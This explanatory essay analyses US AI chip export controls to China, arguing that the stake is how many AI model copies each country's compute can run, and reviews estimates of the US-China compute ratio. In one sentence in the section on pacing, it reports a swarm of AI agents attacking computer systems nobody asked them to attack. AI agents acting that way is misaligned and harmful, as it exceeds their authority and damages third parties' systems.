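# AI workforce size as the stake in chip export controls

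## What AI chips do and what the export controls restrict

AI chips are specialised processors for training and running artificial intelligence models. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted their sale to China, mainly to keep a lead in AI and its military and economic uses. Public discussion of these export controls tends to focus on whether Chinese companies can still train models as good as the American ones. The same chips also run the models after training, so a country with more chips can put more AI to work at the same time. Some analysts think this matters more than the effect on training.

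### Training, inference and tokens

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to predict the next piece of a text. Training finds those numbers. The chips process trillions of words, compare the model's prediction at each point with the actual text, and adjust the parameters slightly after each batch. A large training run occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months and leaves the company with a file containing the finished parameters.

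Inference is using that file to do work. The model takes in a request as tokens, small pieces of text that are often shorter than a word, and produces its reply one token at a time. Each new token requires another pass through the parameters, so the amount of computing a job needs depends heavily on how many tokens it uses. A short answer might use a few hundred tokens, while a model that reasons at length before answering, or works on a large program for hours, can use millions.

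The computing power behind AI is usually called compute. *Beyond Chips*, a 2026 overview of the controls by the think tank American Action Forum, defines it as the chips and infrastructure needed to train, deploy and improve AI systems. Training and inference (running a trained model) use the same supply of compute, so a company that is short of chips has to choose between building its next model and running more of its present one.

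### One model, many copies

Anyone who has a trained model's file can duplicate it at almost no cost, but running it costs money. Each running instance is a copy, and many copies of one model can work on unrelated jobs at once. In practice, a group of chips holds one set of parameters and serves many streams of work at the same time, so a copy is best thought of as one of those streams. An agent is a copy that has a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and works through many steps on its own.

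The machines that trained a model can afterwards run a great many copies of it, and a little arithmetic explains why. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, and inference about two. So a cluster, meaning a large group of connected chips, can process roughly three tokens in inference in the time that it needed for one in training. If it trained the model on *D* tokens in *T* seconds, and each copy produces *s* tokens a second, then

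copies ≈ 3*D* / (*T* × *s*).

As a round-number illustration, if a model is trained on 15 trillion tokens over 100 days and each copy produces 50 tokens a second, the training cluster could run about 100,000 copies. Real systems fall short of the formula because producing tokens one after another leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. The model's size cancels out of the formula because a bigger model takes more computation to run but also needed a bigger cluster to train.

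The best-known estimate is higher. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on what AI might achieve if things go well, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the resources used to train a model could be "repurposed to run millions of instances" of it. He added that this matched the cluster sizes people were projecting for about 2027, and that each copy would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work separately or together on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, much as a capable employee would. He called them collectively a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

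Amodei was defining the term "powerful AI" in this passage, which people often cite as a forecast of how many AI workers there will be. Millions of instances is one of the properties he listed, along with being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and he gave no calculation for it. He gave more support for the speed, noting in a footnote that the AI systems of the time could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20, and that the effects of larger models and faster chips on speed had so far roughly cancelled out. He also warned that the physical world, or the software that a copy has to deal with, may respond too slowly for the speed to be useful.

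Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeated the sentence almost word for word and kept the 2027 date. Fortune (2026) reported it as a prediction, together with his newer image of a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel laureates. The 50 million figure is illustrative, not an estimate of how many copies a given number of chips could run. Despite all these cautions, whoever can train a large model can also run very many copies of it, and the number depends on the chips, which is enough for the purpose here.

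### Why a chip resembles factory equipment

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute and AI policy, explains the effect of export controls by comparing compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent flagship product, but it cannot make many units, each unit costs more, and it has little room to try other products. Similarly, a country with few chips can gather enough to build one first-rate model and still lack the capacity to run it for everyone who could use it.

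The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 a little over four months after OpenAI released o1, with about the same performance, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. This is unsurprising on Heim's account, because even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so a much smaller total can still be enough to train one. A model of equal quality is therefore weak evidence of how many copies each side can run, though many people took R1's release as proof that the controls had failed.

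This does not show that the controls succeeded, either. Controls are worst at preventing a single flagship model, so if having one very capable model matters most, the factory comparison weakens their supporters' case. Heim's defence of the controls works only if volume matters too.

Unlike a car factory, which takes months to retool, a data centre can quickly switch many of its chips from training to inference. The number of copies a country could run if it used every chip for inference is therefore a ceiling. Actual use will be lower because the country's companies will also use chips for training and experiments.

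Below that ceiling, each additional chip runs more copies of an existing model, as long as there is electricity for the chip and work for the copies to do.

### What an export control is

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, administers the controls on "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its main legal authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the licensing procedure. BIS sets technical parameters, and a chip that meets them needs a licence for certain destinations. BIS and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State review the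 exporter's application, and BIS has 90 days to decide or refer it to the president.

Whether an exporter gets a licence depends heavily on the standard of review. Under a "presumption of denial", the government refuses the application unless the applicant produces enough evidence to overcome the presumption. Under "case-by-case review", it judges the application without that presumption. The government can therefore open or close a market without changing which chips need a licence, as it did in 2026.

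Under the US foreign direct product rules, a chip made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment can also need an American licence, even if it never enters the United States. This matters because American firms design the leading chips, but much of the manufacturing happens in Taiwan. Governments concentrate on chips because chips are physical objects from a narrow and specialised supply chain, as CNAS points out. Know-how is harder to control because it spreads through published papers, staff who talk, and models trained on the outputs of other models.

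A rule with technical thresholds gives companies a reason to design chips around them, and Nvidia did so twice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). After the first rules covered its A100 and H100 chips, Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek used the H800. When BIS extended the rules to cover those versions, Nvidia released the H20, a modified H100 with less processing power but fast memory.

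Slow links between chips mainly hamper training, where thousands of chips must keep exchanging results. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory, matters mainly for inference, because the chip must fetch the model's parameters repeatedly as it produces tokens. The H20, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence until the spring of 2025, had fast memory and so was well suited to running copies of a model. If the number of copies is the main stake, this was a serious gap in the controls, and Heim made a similar complaint in a piece published by RAND. The January 2026 rule limits both processing performance and memory bandwidth.

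### The controls since 2022

The October 2022 rules restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened them in October 2023 to cover the redesigned chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration's BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for chip licensing. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, though BIS formally removed most of it only in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, then reversed itself in August and approved sales in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200, and BIS's *Revision to License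 Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January 2026 by moving such chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026.

US permission to sell chips to China does not guarantee that they will be used there. Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology, and in November 2026 Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

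Remote access means renting computing power in a data centre abroad instead of importing the chips. A copy of an AI running in Malaysia can serve a company in Shenzhen because only text and data have to cross the border. The controls on physical exports did not cover such rentals, a gap that the Diffusion Rule would have narrowed. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, gives the example of Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from chips in Southeast Asia. The new rule requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to prevent circumvention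 through third countries, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

The number of AI copies a country's companies can run depends on how much compute they can use, wherever the chips are located. The export controls restrict that compute imperfectly. The American Action Forum lists smuggling, front companies and uneven rules among allies as ways around them, and concludes that the controls are better at slowing China than at stopping it.

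Heim called AI systems "virtual employees" and argued that the number an economy can deploy depends directly on its compute. He put the American advantage at roughly ten to one, but a chart in the same commentary gives shares of 77 per cent for the United States and 12 per cent for China, a ratio of about six and a half to one. A more careful unit is the AI worker, which is the amount of AI activity needed to do one person's daily work, counting only tasks that AI can do. An AI worker need not correspond to one copy of an AI system, since a fast copy may do several people's work and a poor one may need constant correction. A country's deployment capacity is the number of AI workers its compute could run at a given time.

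Heim expected this advantage to compound into a broader economic one, and thought deployment at scale might be a better measure of AI leadership than the quality of the best model. This claim goes much further than the one about production lines. A factory with ten times the equipment does not earn ten times the profit if it runs out of steel or customers, and a country may likewise run out of useful work for its AI or other things the work requires. If export controls leave one country able to run several times more AI workers than another, how large an economic advantage does that give it?

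## The argument that more AI workers bring national advantage

Defenders of the chip controls agree that compute will matter a great deal to national power, but they disagree about how. Amodei's early argument was about which countries would have very advanced AI at all, while Heim's was about how much of it each country could run. Both describe AI as a workforce, so their arguments look more alike than they are.

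### Amodei's case in 2025

In January 2025, Amodei and the former White House official Matt Pottinger called for strong export controls in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). Later that month, about a week after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) replied to the view that the model had made the controls pointless. The reasoning was that if a Chinese company could now build a good model cheaply, perhaps chips mattered less than Amodei and Pottinger had supposed.

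Amodei's reply depends on what AI companies do with savings. Models improve as companies spend more on training. In his invented example, a $1 million model might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Better methods make each step cheaper, so a technique that doubles the value of compute brings the 40 per cent model down to $5 million. Amodei argues that companies still spend as much as before, or more, to get a smarter model, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. He guessed that better methods were cutting costs about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's cheap model was roughly what that trend predicted by then, and American companies would soon be using the same techniques with larger budgets.

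Amodei argued that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, the world would be "bipolar", with both countries having such AI and making extremely fast progress in science and technology. If China did not get them, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, and only the United States and its allies would have these models. Amodei thought that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips, so they were the main influence on which of these worlds came about.

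Amodei did not expect the bipolar world to stay balanced. Even with equal AI, he thought, China would probably direct more talent and money to military uses, and its industrial base could then help it take a commanding lead. In the unipolar world, he thought a temporary American lead might become durable because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems, but he said it was unclear whether that world would last. He added in a footnote that the goal was to stop authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share in the medical and scientific benefits.

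Amodei was not very worried about smuggling. According to press reports, DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. He argued that traders can hide $1 billion of business but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

The essay gives no count of AI workers. It treats millions of chips as the threshold for building the model at all, and a country that reaches the threshold has roughly what its rival has. In this argument, a ten-to-one compute ratio therefore matters only if it leaves the country with less compute below the threshold.

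The following month, Amodei came closer to describing a workforce in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. When the host, Jordan Schneider, asked how AI progress might turn into national power, Amodei asked him to imagine a new country of 10 million people, all Nobel Prize winners and expert in any field. He said such a country would greatly speed up the economy and science, and probably help with controlling drone swarms and analysing intelligence. He treated the step from geniuses to national power as nearly self-evident, using the word "presumably". *The Adolescence of Technology* used a figure of 50 million eleven months later, but the fivefold increase is not evidence about compute. Amodei also told Schneider that Washington should ban the H20, a chip suited to inference, because the new reasoning models involve more inference. He did not mention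 how many AI workers the chips could run.

### Heim's case for counting workers

In a spring 2025 commentary for RAND, Heim wrote that China would probably match American models within the year, and that Washington should stop judging who was ahead by comparing models. Even with equal models, he argued, the tenfold American lead in compute would mean ten times as many AI employees, who could work in drug discovery, logistics, industrial robotics and AI research.

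The step from compute to workers is a piece of arithmetic:

AI workers = (compute × share used for inference) ÷ compute needed per AI worker.

A tenfold American lead in compute means a tenfold lead in AI workers only if both countries give the same share of their chips to inference and need the same compute per worker. Heim roughly addresses the share by saying that the two countries divide their compute among similar activities. He says less about compute per worker. If Chinese companies got the same work out of half the compute, the workforce ratio would fall from ten to one to five to one, and a shortage of chips gives them a strong reason to try. Heim would probably expect them to need more compute per worker instead, since the manufacturer in his factory comparison has older machines and higher unit costs.

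Heim's argument and Amodei's fail under different conditions. An excellent Chinese model would count against Amodei's unipolar world but wouldn't weaken Heim's argument, because Heim predicted one. If an economy quickly runs out of good uses for additional AI workers, most of Heim's tenfold lead is worth little, but Amodei's argument still holds as long as China has no such AI at all.

### The CNAS and Anthropic versions

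In a July 2025 report on global compute, CNAS treats deployment as one of several advantages. The country with the most compute can train the most advanced systems, improve them, deploy them at scale, and run the experiments that lead to better methods. CNAS expects these advantages to form a "self-reinforcing cycle" that other countries would find increasingly hard to break into. It accepts that models are getting cheaper, citing an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months, but argues that the supply of compute still drives how widely a country can use them.

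CNAS also cares more than Heim does about deployment abroad. It argues that the country supplying the world's compute will have leverage over the rules for using it, so it wants Washington to sell chips to partners as well as deny them to China. One deal it discusses would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. CNAS warns that relying mainly on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival suppliers, which partly concedes the point to opponents of all controls.

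Feith (2026), a former US official, told the Senate Banking Committee that compute would probably be decisive because frontier AI increasingly benefits from scale. He granted that China had first-rate engineers, enormous energy resources and a government able to mobilise both.

The fullest statement by a company is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May. It divides the competition into four fronts:

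- intelligence, meaning who develops the most capable models;
- domestic adoption, meaning who integrates AI best into business and government;
- global distribution, meaning whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on;
- resilience, meaning who stays politically stable through the economic change.

Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it expects the capabilities of the best models to have the largest geopolitical effects and to drive adoption and exports. Heim's ranking is nearly the reverse. Anthropic argues that compute matters on every front, but it focuses mostly on compute's role in research. More compute lets researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms. Those algorithms produce better models, which then do a growing share of the research.

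The paper's title refers to two scenarios. In the first, Washington tightens the controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, so China does not have models as good as that year's American releases until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington does not act and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China's chip industry is weak and its models are slightly worse, but it gains ground by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad, with the help of American chips that its companies have bought, smuggled or rented. Even so, the second scenario is hard to reconcile with the view that the number of AI workers alone determines national advantage, because the country that makes better use of its AI comes out ahead.

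Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful", but says in the same paper that American models are "at least several months" ahead. It attributes the narrow gap to Chinese talent, smuggling, rented data centres abroad and distillation (training a model on outputs harvested from a rival's model). There is evidence of smuggling. US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, more than the $1 billion that Amodei thought traders could hide, although the alleged scheme was eventually discovered. Anthropic's explanation may well be right, but it makes the claim of success difficult to test, because a wide gap would count as proof that the controls work, while a narrow gap would be blamed on leaks rather than counted against that claim.

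### The argument in six premises

Put together, these versions give an argument with six premises:

1. The compute that a country can use determines how many AI workers it can run.
2. The two countries' AI workers are about equally good.
3. Additional AI workers are valuable, even to a country that already has a great many.
4. Companies, laboratories and armed forces actually put them to use.
5. The gains make further gains easier, so the lead grows or at least lasts.
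6. Export controls make the compute ratio larger than it would otherwise be, for long enough to matter.

If all six premises are true, the controls bring a lasting national advantage. If only premise 5 is false, they still bring an advantage, but it lasts only as long as the difference in compute. That could be worth having, but it is much less than most of these authors promise.

Heim's argument relies on nearly the whole list. He assumes that American and Chinese models are equally good, which lets him infer the workforce ratio directly from the compute ratio. Better American models would strengthen his conclusion, but a Chinese model that is better, or that does the same work with far less compute, could undermine it. His definition of leadership includes using AI at scale, but he treats this as a goal for the United States and gives no evidence that the country is achieving it. He covers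 compounding in two sentences, saying that AI raises productivity and innovation, which strengthen the foundations of national power.

Amodei's 2025 essay doesn't require equal quality, since in the unipolar world China has nothing comparable to count. It does require compute to work as a threshold, and it depends more on the controls than any other version does, because he thought nothing else could keep China below that threshold. His argument needs self-reinforcement only to support the hope that the lead would last. Anthropic wants American models to be one or two years better, which would make premise 2 false, and relies heavily on the feedback from compute to algorithms. CNAS also relies on feedback, and adds its own premise that countries running AI on American hardware will go along with American rules.

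None of them does much to establish premise 3. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that democracies need capable AI to defend themselves, but argues that Amodei, in his more recent writing, asserts the link between a lead in AI and national power without demonstrating it. The same objection applies to the others. Drones need minerals, factories and trained engineers, and the country with the best model for hard mathematics may not be the one with AI in the most factories. Bauschard would rather ask which specific capability lets one side do something that the other cannot counter. This seems right. Most AI workers cannot do physical work, so having ten times as many of them need not be decisive, even though having ten times as many people would be.

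### The case for selling chips to China

The best-known opponent of the controls is Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and was its chief executive until November 2026. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, have made similar arguments. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Huang and his allies argue that tighter controls would speed up China's progress towards self-reliance and waste an opportunity to keep China dependent on American compute.

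The reasoning is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will write their software for those chips, and Huawei will lose the sales and experience it needs to improve its own. If Washington bans Nvidia's sales to China, that demand goes to Huawei. On this view, China eventually has a chip supply that nobody abroad can cut off, and perhaps exports chips too, while American firms lose a large market and Washington loses its leverage.

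Huang and Sacks can accept all of this and still hold that AI workers have value. They mostly dispute premise 6, because they say that controls that widen the gap now will narrow it later. Rhodium Group's estimates are consistent with both effects. Strict enforcement would roughly double the compute ratio in 2027, but by 2030 the result would depend mainly on how quickly Chinese chip production grows.

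When Schneider put Nvidia's argument to Amodei in the 2025 interview, Amodei conceded part of it, saying that China probably would catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. But he thought this hardly mattered, because the contest would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. If the next few years decide who leads, a customer's dependence in 2035 is worth very little. But a long commercial relationship could be worth more than a brief lead if AI develops gradually, as Huang holds when he plays down recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build better AI).

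Anthropic has two replies to the self-reliance argument. The first is that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls, so China was seeking independence anyway. The second is that American chips can help Huawei abroad. In the paper's second scenario, China can export its own older chips because American ones meet part of the demand at home. The dependence argument is also weak because it requires the customer's cooperation. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports show that it takes the danger of dependence seriously, and they limit how much dependence Washington can create by approving sales.

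### Commercial interests on both sides

Nvidia makes money from every chip it sells in China, and Huang's argument would justify selling as many as possible. The company's influence on enforcement is also controversial. According to press reports summarised by Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, the supplier of rented compute, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 amid a scandal over his relationship with a Megaspeed executive, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) and Rhodium Group. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist later that month.

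Anthropic, by contrast, sells access to models and stands to gain from export controls. Controls raise costs for its Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers, including Anthropic. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) accuses the company's chief executive of acting on that interest. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports a milder version of the point from Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who said that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. State media have an obvious interest of their own, but American critics also raise the matter. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed that the industry slow down, the company was preparing to list its shares, had made a profit for two consecutive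 quarters and was ahead of its competitors commercially.

Amodei has also lobbied Congress. In February 2026 he met Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee and then its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, who announced the same day that she would introduce a bipartisan bill to ban certain chip sales to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026).

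Anthropic has also turned down business. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said that since September 2025 it had refused to serve firms majority-owned by Chinese entities anywhere in the world, and that no other frontier AI company did so. Giving up those sales is some evidence of sincerity, but Anthropic would still benefit from weaker rivals. Such interests deserve the most suspicion where outsiders cannot check a claim, as with Amodei's dates for very advanced AI and Huang's confidence that Chinese customers would stay dependent. The calculation of how many AI workers a given amount of compute could run is much easier to check.

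### Using the lead to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei began to describe a different use for an American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps: independent evaluators working inside the AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger.

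The essay also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as quoted by Stan, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres outside China. In Bauschard's account of the reasoning, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, those projects overtake them, and Amodei feared that China would then take the safety risks that American companies were trying to avoid, or would be able to dominate democracies militarily. Export controls lengthen the lead, so democracies can slow down more without being overtaken.

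He had already raised this idea in the ChinaTalk interview, where he imagined that the United States might use six months of a two-year lead to make its own systems safe. He was less worried then about remote access, because he thought an American provider could cut it off at once, though he wanted it stopped before it reached a large scale. By 2026 the main proposal was to slow down, and the controls were among the conditions for doing so.

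The change is in tension with premise 5. In January 2025, the argument was that AI that builds better AI might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, while "holding the line on export controls". A country that restrains this process cannot also count on its full effect to extend the lead. Pacing requires only that the controls slow China enough for the United States to slow itself without losing first place.

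Even that may be a lot to ask. A six-month delay would leave American models two months ahead if their lead is eight months, a figure consistent with Anthropic's "several", and 18 months ahead if it is 24. The larger margin depends on a lead that the controls have not yet produced, since 24 months is the top of the range that Anthropic hopes tighter policy could secure.

The pacing argument is about who has the most capable model and has little to do with the number of AI workers, but a slowdown would make Heim's argument more important. If American companies hold back and Chinese companies catch up, the two countries' models will be closer in capability, and the United States' remaining advantage will be its capacity to run more copies. Companies could still run more copies of existing models during a pause on building better ones.

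Coordination with China is the hardest step to combine with the controls. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants it while restricting China's access to compute. Anthropic holds that talks go best when the United States has a large lead, presumably because China then has more reason to make a deal. Bauschard worries that a large lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics warning that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might disrupt the American effort or move against Taiwan before the advantage became permanent.

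## Counting the compute each country can use

Published estimates of the American lead in compute run from about two to one to more than a hundred to one. Most of the spread arises because analysts measure different things: some count chips and others computing power, and some compare what the countries have while others compare what they made this year. The argument about AI workers needs the compute that each country's companies can actually use. Counting that takes five steps:

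1. List the AI chips by type.
2. Convert each type into H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses different chips as a number of Nvidia H100s with the same total performance.
3. Add the chips that the big foreign suppliers' sales figures miss, such as smuggled chips and those from domestic manufacturers.
4. Subtract chips that are broken, not yet installed or without electricity.
5. Decide whether a chip counts for the country of its owner, the country where it stands or the country of its user.

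### Converting chips into a common unit

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, converts chip counts into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. "8-bit" refers to how precisely the chip stores each number. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so mixing the two precisions can make a count wrong by a factor of two.

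H100-equivalents measure capacity for training better than capacity for inference. Nvidia's H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100. But it has fast memory, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes it as arguably better than the H100 at serving a finished model. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which come to 224,000 H100-equivalents. Counting each one as a full H100 would add almost 1.3 million H100-equivalents to China's total.

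The American count, by contrast, is too low. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. The newest chips are therefore better at inference than their H100 rating suggests, and American companies own most of them. Epoch AI's new inference index accounts for memory and communication between chips, so national counts in that unit would give a better estimate of each country's AI workforce than the counts below.

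### Adding up China's chips

ChinaTalk worked through the count for China, for roughly the end of 2025:

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
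| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The first line is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The last is the least reliable because ChinaTalk guessed a range for each known cluster that Chinese companies use abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, then applied a multiplier to account for clusters that nobody has found.

A second ChinaTalk estimate, which worked backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, also came to about 2.8 million. Even so, ChinaTalk trusts the total only to within a factor of ten. The stated range is much narrower than that, but it runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends, which makes it wider than it needs to be unless the four errors tend to go in the same direction.

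Huawei's chips make up about 700,000 of the 904,000 from Chinese manufacturers, but China did not make all their parts. According to Heim's RAND commentary, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) for Huawei through a front company, enough to provide the computing power of about a million H100s. Those dies belong in a count of China's stock, but they are poor evidence of how many chips China can make itself.

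Published counts for both countries mostly omit the fourth step of the procedure. ChinaTalk doesn't subtract worn-out chips, and Epoch AI doesn't adjust its figures for the weeks or months between a chip's delivery and its first use. Nvidia won't service large clusters of smuggled chips, and outsiders have not established whether Huawei's chips perform as advertised.

### Owner, location or user

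Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts AI compute by owner. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, which totalled about 20 million H100-equivalents. Google alone had around 5 million. Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent, so the five American companies led by about 14 to 1.

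That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents, lowers the ratio to a little over 8 to 1.

A count by location gives a slightly lower figure. Epoch AI used customs records and Chinese production data to work out where chips have gone since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, or roughly 7 to 1. Lists of known data centres are less reliable for this purpose. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but the Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's cluster data, warns that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because so much of China's computing infrastructure is hidden.

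ChinaTalk's total includes rented chips, so it can be used to count compute by user. If Chinese companies use 2.8 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, everyone else uses about 17 million, so the American lead can't be more than about 6 to 1. Subtracting a million for what Chinese customers rent from the holdings of the five big American companies gives a ratio of a little under 5 to 1, and including other American owners would raise it somewhat. A reasonable central estimate for the end of 2025 is therefore 5 or 6 to 1. The uncertainty is large, since the maximum ratio would be about 10 to 1 at one end of ChinaTalk's range and about 3 to 1 at the other.

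Counting compute by user is the right way to estimate how many AI workers a country has in peacetime, because rented chips run copies of an AI just as well as owned ones do. In a confrontation, the chips' location matters more, because the US government can order a cloud company to cut off a customer but can't switch off chips in Inner Mongolia.

American compute also serves people abroad. OpenAI has around a billion users worldwide, and many of the AI copies running on its chips work for people in Germany or India. These ratios don't account for this, so they all overstate how much of the AI workforce works for the American economy, though American companies keep most of the revenue and control.

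"User" can also mean the laboratory that runs the model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together these come to less than a third of the world's supply. Much of the rest goes to other cloud customers, or to choosing the posts and advertisements that people see on Google and Meta, which is not the kind of work a virtual employee would do.

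The gap is smaller between single laboratories than between countries. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about 9 times as much compute as China, but that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that such concentrated compute is what counts, because China needs only one laboratory that can match the Americans. That is a good reason to compare laboratories when the question is who trains the best model, but the number of AI workers in an economy depends on the country's total compute.

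### Why the published ratios disagree

CSIS also supplies the best-known low estimate of the US lead, about 3 to 1. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million by the end of 2025. (A heading in the paper gives 4.8 million for China, but the items under it total 4.6 million.) The projection leaves out smuggled chips and foreign clouds, and it counts every chip equally. About 1.9 million of the Chinese chips were H20s and a similar model, which at the H20's rating amount to fewer than 300,000 H100-equivalents. Even if China's other chips had all matched the H100, which they did not, its total would be about 3 million H100-equivalents. CSIS itself says the gap in computing power is wider than the gap in chip numbers.

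Chip quality makes a large difference to computing capacity. According to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026), Nvidia accounts for about half of the AI chips installed worldwide but as much as two-thirds of their computing capacity. If its share is two-thirds, the average Nvidia chip has twice the capacity of the average chip from other makers.

Heim's two ratios, ten to one in his text and about six and a half to one in his chart, compare computing power, so they are higher than CSIS's, as expected. Later estimates have stayed in the same range. In November 2026, Dan Wang put the ratio at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

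The lowest ratio, 2.2 to 1, comes from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who gave the United States 46 per cent of global computing capacity and China 21 per cent (Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). "Computing capacity" is broader than AI compute and would normally include ordinary servers, of which China has many.

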